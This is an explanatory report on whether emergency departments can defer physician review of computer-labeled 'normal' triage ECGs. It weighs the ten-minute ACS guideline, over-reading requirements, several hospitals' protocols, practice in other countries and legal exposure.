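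The man in the earlier example arrived at 2:00 and had his ECG at 2:06, so the technician has four minutes to find someone to read it before the limit at 2:10. Deferring the reading until 4:00 misses the limit by 110 minutes. A 30-minute cap on the wait would also miss it, even though the cap removes most of the added risk. A technician can delay paging a physician who is finishing a conversation, but not for much longer than that.

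Most of the evidence for the limit is about recording the ECG early. Rao and colleagues cite studies in which patients with a STEMI got treatment sooner, and fewer died, when ambulance crews recorded an ECG and the hospital acted on it. These studies are a good reason to record the man's ECG by 2:10, but they provide little evidence on whether a person must also look at it by then if the computer has called it normal. The guideline's sections on initial assessment don't mention computer interpretation.

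### Whether the computer counts as the reader

The hospital recommendation calls for "acquisition and interpretation of an ECG within 10 minutes" but doesn't specify who should interpret it. In the text that explains the recommendation, Rao and colleagues give the goal as interpretation "by a trained clinician", so a computer reading alone doesn't meet it, even if it is ready within seconds.

The guideline's recommendations also include steps that a printed label doesn't prompt. Staff should compare a nondiagnostic tracing with the patient's earlier ones and repeat it during the visit. If symptoms continue, ambulance crews should also place electrodes on the patient's back to look for a heart attack in the rear wall of the heart. In a study cited by the guideline, crews recorded repeat ECGs from 728 patients with suspected ACS, and 8% had a STEMI that appeared only after a nondiagnostic first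 tracing, at a median of 12 minutes. A department fails to follow two of these recommendations if a technician files the first tracing and nobody is responsible for ordering the next one.

"Trained clinician" is broader than "physician", a difference that has received little attention in the debate about deferral. Rao and colleagues write that trained paramedics can identify STEMI "with high accuracy". Deutsch and colleagues, writing before the 2025 guideline, say in their abstract that the American Heart Association advises interpretation by a physician, but in their introduction they describe the advice as screening by "a clinician". If a triage nurse trained to read ECGs checked each tracing the computer read as normal, the department would meet the recommendation as worded without a physician having to stop work.

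Having a nurse read these tracings might not be much safer than deferring review. The accuracy claimed for paramedics applies to STEMI, and most of the tracings that worry critics don't meet STEMI criteria. Emergency physicians recognized the problem in only six of McLaren's 16 patients, and a nurse would probably do no better. A nurse could still catch the most obvious errors, such as the occasional tracing that is labeled normal but meets the full STEMI criteria.

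The person reading the ECG also has to look for findings considered equivalent to STEMI. Rao and colleagues want patients with these findings to get the same urgent treatment as patients with STEMI, and the American College of Cardiology's 2022 pathway for chest pain in emergency departments lists hyperacute T waves among them. So even if a normal label reliably excluded STEMI, it wouldn't exclude all the findings that American cardiologists now treat as equivalent.

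### Patients without suspected ACS

The recommendation covers only patients with suspected ACS, but departments also record triage ECGs for many other patients. Noll and colleagues describe a "creep" toward recording more triage ECGs in response to the ten-minute guidance. A department could therefore defer review of some tracings without breaching the recommendation, but it is hard to say how many.

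At Baystate, chest pain was the reason for 58% of the computer-normal ECGs and a suspected rhythm problem for 19%. The patients with suspected rhythm problems are most clearly exempt. Whether the exemption covers many of the remaining 23% is doubtful, because the hospital's protocol calls for an ECG for "any atypical symptoms consistent with ACS", such as nausea or pain in the upper abdomen, and a nurse who records one for that reason has at least some suspicion of ACS. Depending on how the department treats this group, physician review could wait for between a fifth and two fifths of the computer-normal ECGs.

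A department can't remove a patient with chest pain from the suspected acute coronary syndrome (ACS) group solely because the computer reads the ECG as normal. Rao and colleagues state that a nondiagnostic first ECG does not exclude ACS and that the tracing may be normal in patients who have it.

British guidance on fainting relies on the computer more than the deferral studies propose. NICE, which writes guidance for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, tells staff assessing someone after a blackout to record an ECG "using automated interpretation" and to treat certain findings on the printout as red flags, including any abnormality of the ST segment or T wave. It asks for a trained professional to review the tracing only if automated interpretation is unavailable. If staff diagnose a simple faint and nothing else worries them, the patient needs no further immediate care and is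 advised to take a copy of the ECG to a family doctor. The computer's interpretation may therefore be the only one made during the visit.

This is a precedent for relying on the label, but not a reassuring one. Staff record an ECG after a faint partly to look for Wolff-Parkinson-White and Brugada syndromes, and the computer can label an ECG "normal" when either is present. NICE provides a second check for most patients whose blackout remains unexplained, because their specialist assessment includes a repeat ECG and a review of earlier ones. Patients who are wrongly told they had a simple faint don't get that check.

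### Other countries and emergency medicine societies

The European Society of Cardiology's 2023 guideline on ACS also sets a target of less than ten minutes for recording and interpreting the ECG. Australia's standard is more explicit about who reads it. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Early assessment* requires "a clinician experienced in interpreting an ECG" to analyze the tracing within ten minutes of the first emergency contact when a patient has acute chest pain or other symptoms that suggest ACS. The commission expects hospitals and ambulance services to have systems that make this possible, and accepts that staff may need to refer the tracing to someone with the right experience. A hospital probably could not defer review of these patients' ECGs and still meet the standard.

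Southern Health, a health region in the Canadian province of Manitoba, checks its hospitals' charts against the same limit. Its *Acute Coronary Syndrome Suspected Standard Orders Chart Audit* form covers ten emergency charts at each regional center and five at each smaller one. One item is whether staff had the ECG "done and read within 10 min". The form doesn't specify who must read the ECG, so an auditor could count the computer's reading, though the region probably didn't intend that.

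Organizations of emergency physicians and nurses have written less on the subject. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) endorsed the 2025 guideline, so it also supports the ten-minute limit. But *Emergency Department Triage* (2025), ACEP's joint policy with the Emergency Nurses Association, doesn't mention ECGs. The two organizations want triage to avoid delaying care and to be limited to what staff need to decide who is seen first. Critics of deferral could cite this policy because deferral could leave a heart attack untreated, and supporters could cite it because repeated interruptions take physicians away from other patients.

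ACEP's *Policy Statements* lists about 300 titles, some on topics as narrow as cleaning ultrasound probes, but none mentions ECGs. Policies with broader titles might touch on deferral, but a physician looking for ACEP's view would have little to rely on besides the cardiology guideline.

### Confirming the computer's reading

Cardiologists have long insisted that a physician check the computer's interpretation, a step they call over-reading. The main American heart societies regard computer interpretation as an aid to the physician and want physicians to over-read every report. In *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms*, Schläpfer and Wellens (2017) call confirmation by an experienced reader "essential".

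GE HealthCare sells ECG software, and its *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm* reports a consensus that a human reader should systematically over-read all computer reports. An Encyclopedia.pub entry on IEC 80601-2-86, an international standard that covers the testing of ECG software, also describes physician over-reading as necessary for the output of every such program.

Over-reading means that a physician confirms the computer's report, which can happen long after triage. Deferring review is compatible with the over-reading requirement as long as the treating physician reads the ECG when the patient's turn comes, but eliminating physician review is not.

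A cardiologist's routine over-reading would cover patients who leave without being seen, provided the hospital sends every triage ECG to the cardiologist and someone phones the patient if the cardiologist finds a problem. A reading the next morning is of little use to a patient who is still in the waiting room.

### What hospitals require

Few hospitals make their triage ECG rules public, so the available examples can't show which arrangement is most common. NHS Scotland's *NHSL MI rule out pathway* (2024) covers suspected ACS in Lanarkshire, and *Dramatically cut delays in review of an EKG* (2010) describes the rule at Huntsville Hospital in Alabama. *Harbor:EKG screening* (Chappell, 2017) lists who may sign tracings at Harbor-UCLA, a public teaching hospital in Los Angeles County. *ECG Triage Tool* (Considine and McCrimmon, 2024) is a single page of rules for an unnamed Scottish department.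 The protocol that Stanley and colleagues describe in East Lancashire goes furthest.

| Policy | Patients | Who must review a computer-normal tracing | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanarkshire | Suspected ACS | Senior staff | Within 10 minutes |
| Huntsville | Chest pain | Emergency physician | Within 5 minutes |
| Harbor-UCLA | Chest pain | Nurse practitioner or senior physician | When the technician hands it over |
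| Considine and McCrimmon | Chest pain | Senior doctor | As soon as possible |
| Considine and McCrimmon | Other symptoms | Clinician who assesses the patient | When the patient's turn comes |
| East Lancashire | Triage patients | Nobody | No limit |

Huntsville's limit is half the national one. James Noland, a nurse practitioner there, called the limit "challenging" in a busy department, where physicians are constantly examining patients, doing procedures and reading X-rays. In Lanarkshire, senior staff must also review any ECG that the ambulance crew recorded, which gives them an earlier tracing to compare with the new one.

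At Harbor-UCLA, somebody still looks at the ECG promptly, but who may sign it depends on the computer's label. A nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients) may sign a tracing only if the computer labels it "Normal Sinus Rhythm". All other tracings must go to an attending physician. Residents in their first three years may look at ECGs but must pass them, even those labeled normal, to an attending or a fourth-year resident for signature.

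This arrangement is probably the easiest way to use the computer's label while satisfying the American guideline, because a trained clinician reads every tracing soon after the technician records it. At Baystate, a similar rule covering all triage ECGs labeled "normal" could have spared physicians up to 4.9 interruptions a day, the same number as deferring review of those tracings would have. But it would have passed those interruptions to nurse practitioners, who have patients of their own. Chappell wrote the page in 2017, and the hospital may have changed its rules since.

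The Scottish triage tool allows deferral only for patients without chest pain. If the machine prints "Normal Sinus Rhythm" for such a patient, staff put the tracing with the patient's card and nobody has to sign it. If it prints anything else, a senior doctor must sign. A tracing labeled "sinus bradycardia, otherwise normal" would go to a doctor, so the tool is stricter on that point than the rule Deutsch and colleagues studied.

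At Baystate, where 42% of patients whose ECGs the computer read as normal had come in for something other than chest pain, the tool would remove about two of the 14.6 daily interruptions. The reduction may be larger in the Scottish department, because its staff also record ECGs for sepsis, seizures, strokes and overdoses.

The tool sorts patients by chest pain rather than by suspected ACS. The symptoms it lists for delayed review include breathlessness, upper abdominal pain and arm pain without an injury, all of which can come from a heart attack. If a clinician suspected ACS in one of these patients, the American guideline would require a reading within ten minutes. Considine and McCrimmon could resolve much of this conflict by moving arm pain and upper abdominal pain to the group that needs a signature.

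The wording is also risky because "normal sinus rhythm" describes only the heart's rhythm, and a machine can print it above a second line that reports a possible heart attack. Considine and McCrimmon surely mean tracings with no other finding, but a hurried nurse might stop at the first line. A rule that named the overall label, "normal ECG", would be safer. Harbor-UCLA's policy has the same problem, although a nurse practitioner there looks at the tracing itself.

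The Derby pilot is the closest evidence on this policy because it included only patients without chest pain. Tabner and colleagues advised against delaying review of these patients' tracings. However, the pilot has no outcome data, so it can't prove that the Scottish tool is dangerous. The tool was due for review in May 2026.

**East Lancashire.** Stanley and colleagues write that the protocol "removed the need for ECGs to be reviewed by clinicians" if the machine called them normal. They add that "certain centers" in the United Kingdom, which they don't name, have introduced similar protocols. Taken literally, this means no physician reviews these ECGs, which conflicts with the consensus on over-reading. But the researchers call it "de-prioritization", which suggests that the treating clinician is still supposed to look at the tracing eventually. They put the terms of the protocol in a supplementary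 table, and their main text mentions no exception for chest pain and no limit on the wait.

NHS Scotland's *Glasgow Emergency Paediatric ECG Guideline (GEPEG)* requires staff to enter the child's name, date of birth and patient number, because the machine may not otherwise apply the right analysis for a child. An emergency physician then goes through a short checklist by hand, whatever the machine has printed. Criteria for adults can also depend on age and sex, so a department that defers review relies partly on staff entering the patient's details correctly.

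### Whether the hospitals behind the studies changed their practice

Of the study hospitals, only East Lancashire appears to have reported adopting deferral. Deutsch and colleagues wrote that they were evaluating "a process change", but their January 2024 paper doesn't report that Baystate made one. Hughes and colleagues, in North Carolina, wrote that limited review "may" reduce interruptions, but they don't describe it as a policy their hospital had adopted.

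Departments considering deferral have almost no published experience from other hospitals to learn from, and even the East Lancashire researchers did not count missed heart attacks. The lack of reports doesn't show that other hospitals rejected the idea, since a hospital can change its triage rules without publishing anything.

### Legal exposure

Guidelines are not law, and Rao and colleagues write that theirs suits most patients but not all and should not replace clinical judgment. This caveat protects a physician who decides that a particular patient's ECG can wait. It is a weaker defense for a blanket policy, because under such a policy no clinician has looked at the tracing or made a decision about it.

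If a patient with chest pain died in the waiting room before a physician had read the ECG, the family's lawyers would presumably cite the class 1 recommendation, and the hospital would have to rely on the cohort studies. A policy of deferring review only for patients without suspected ACS would be easier to defend, provided the triage notes recorded why staff did not suspect ACS.
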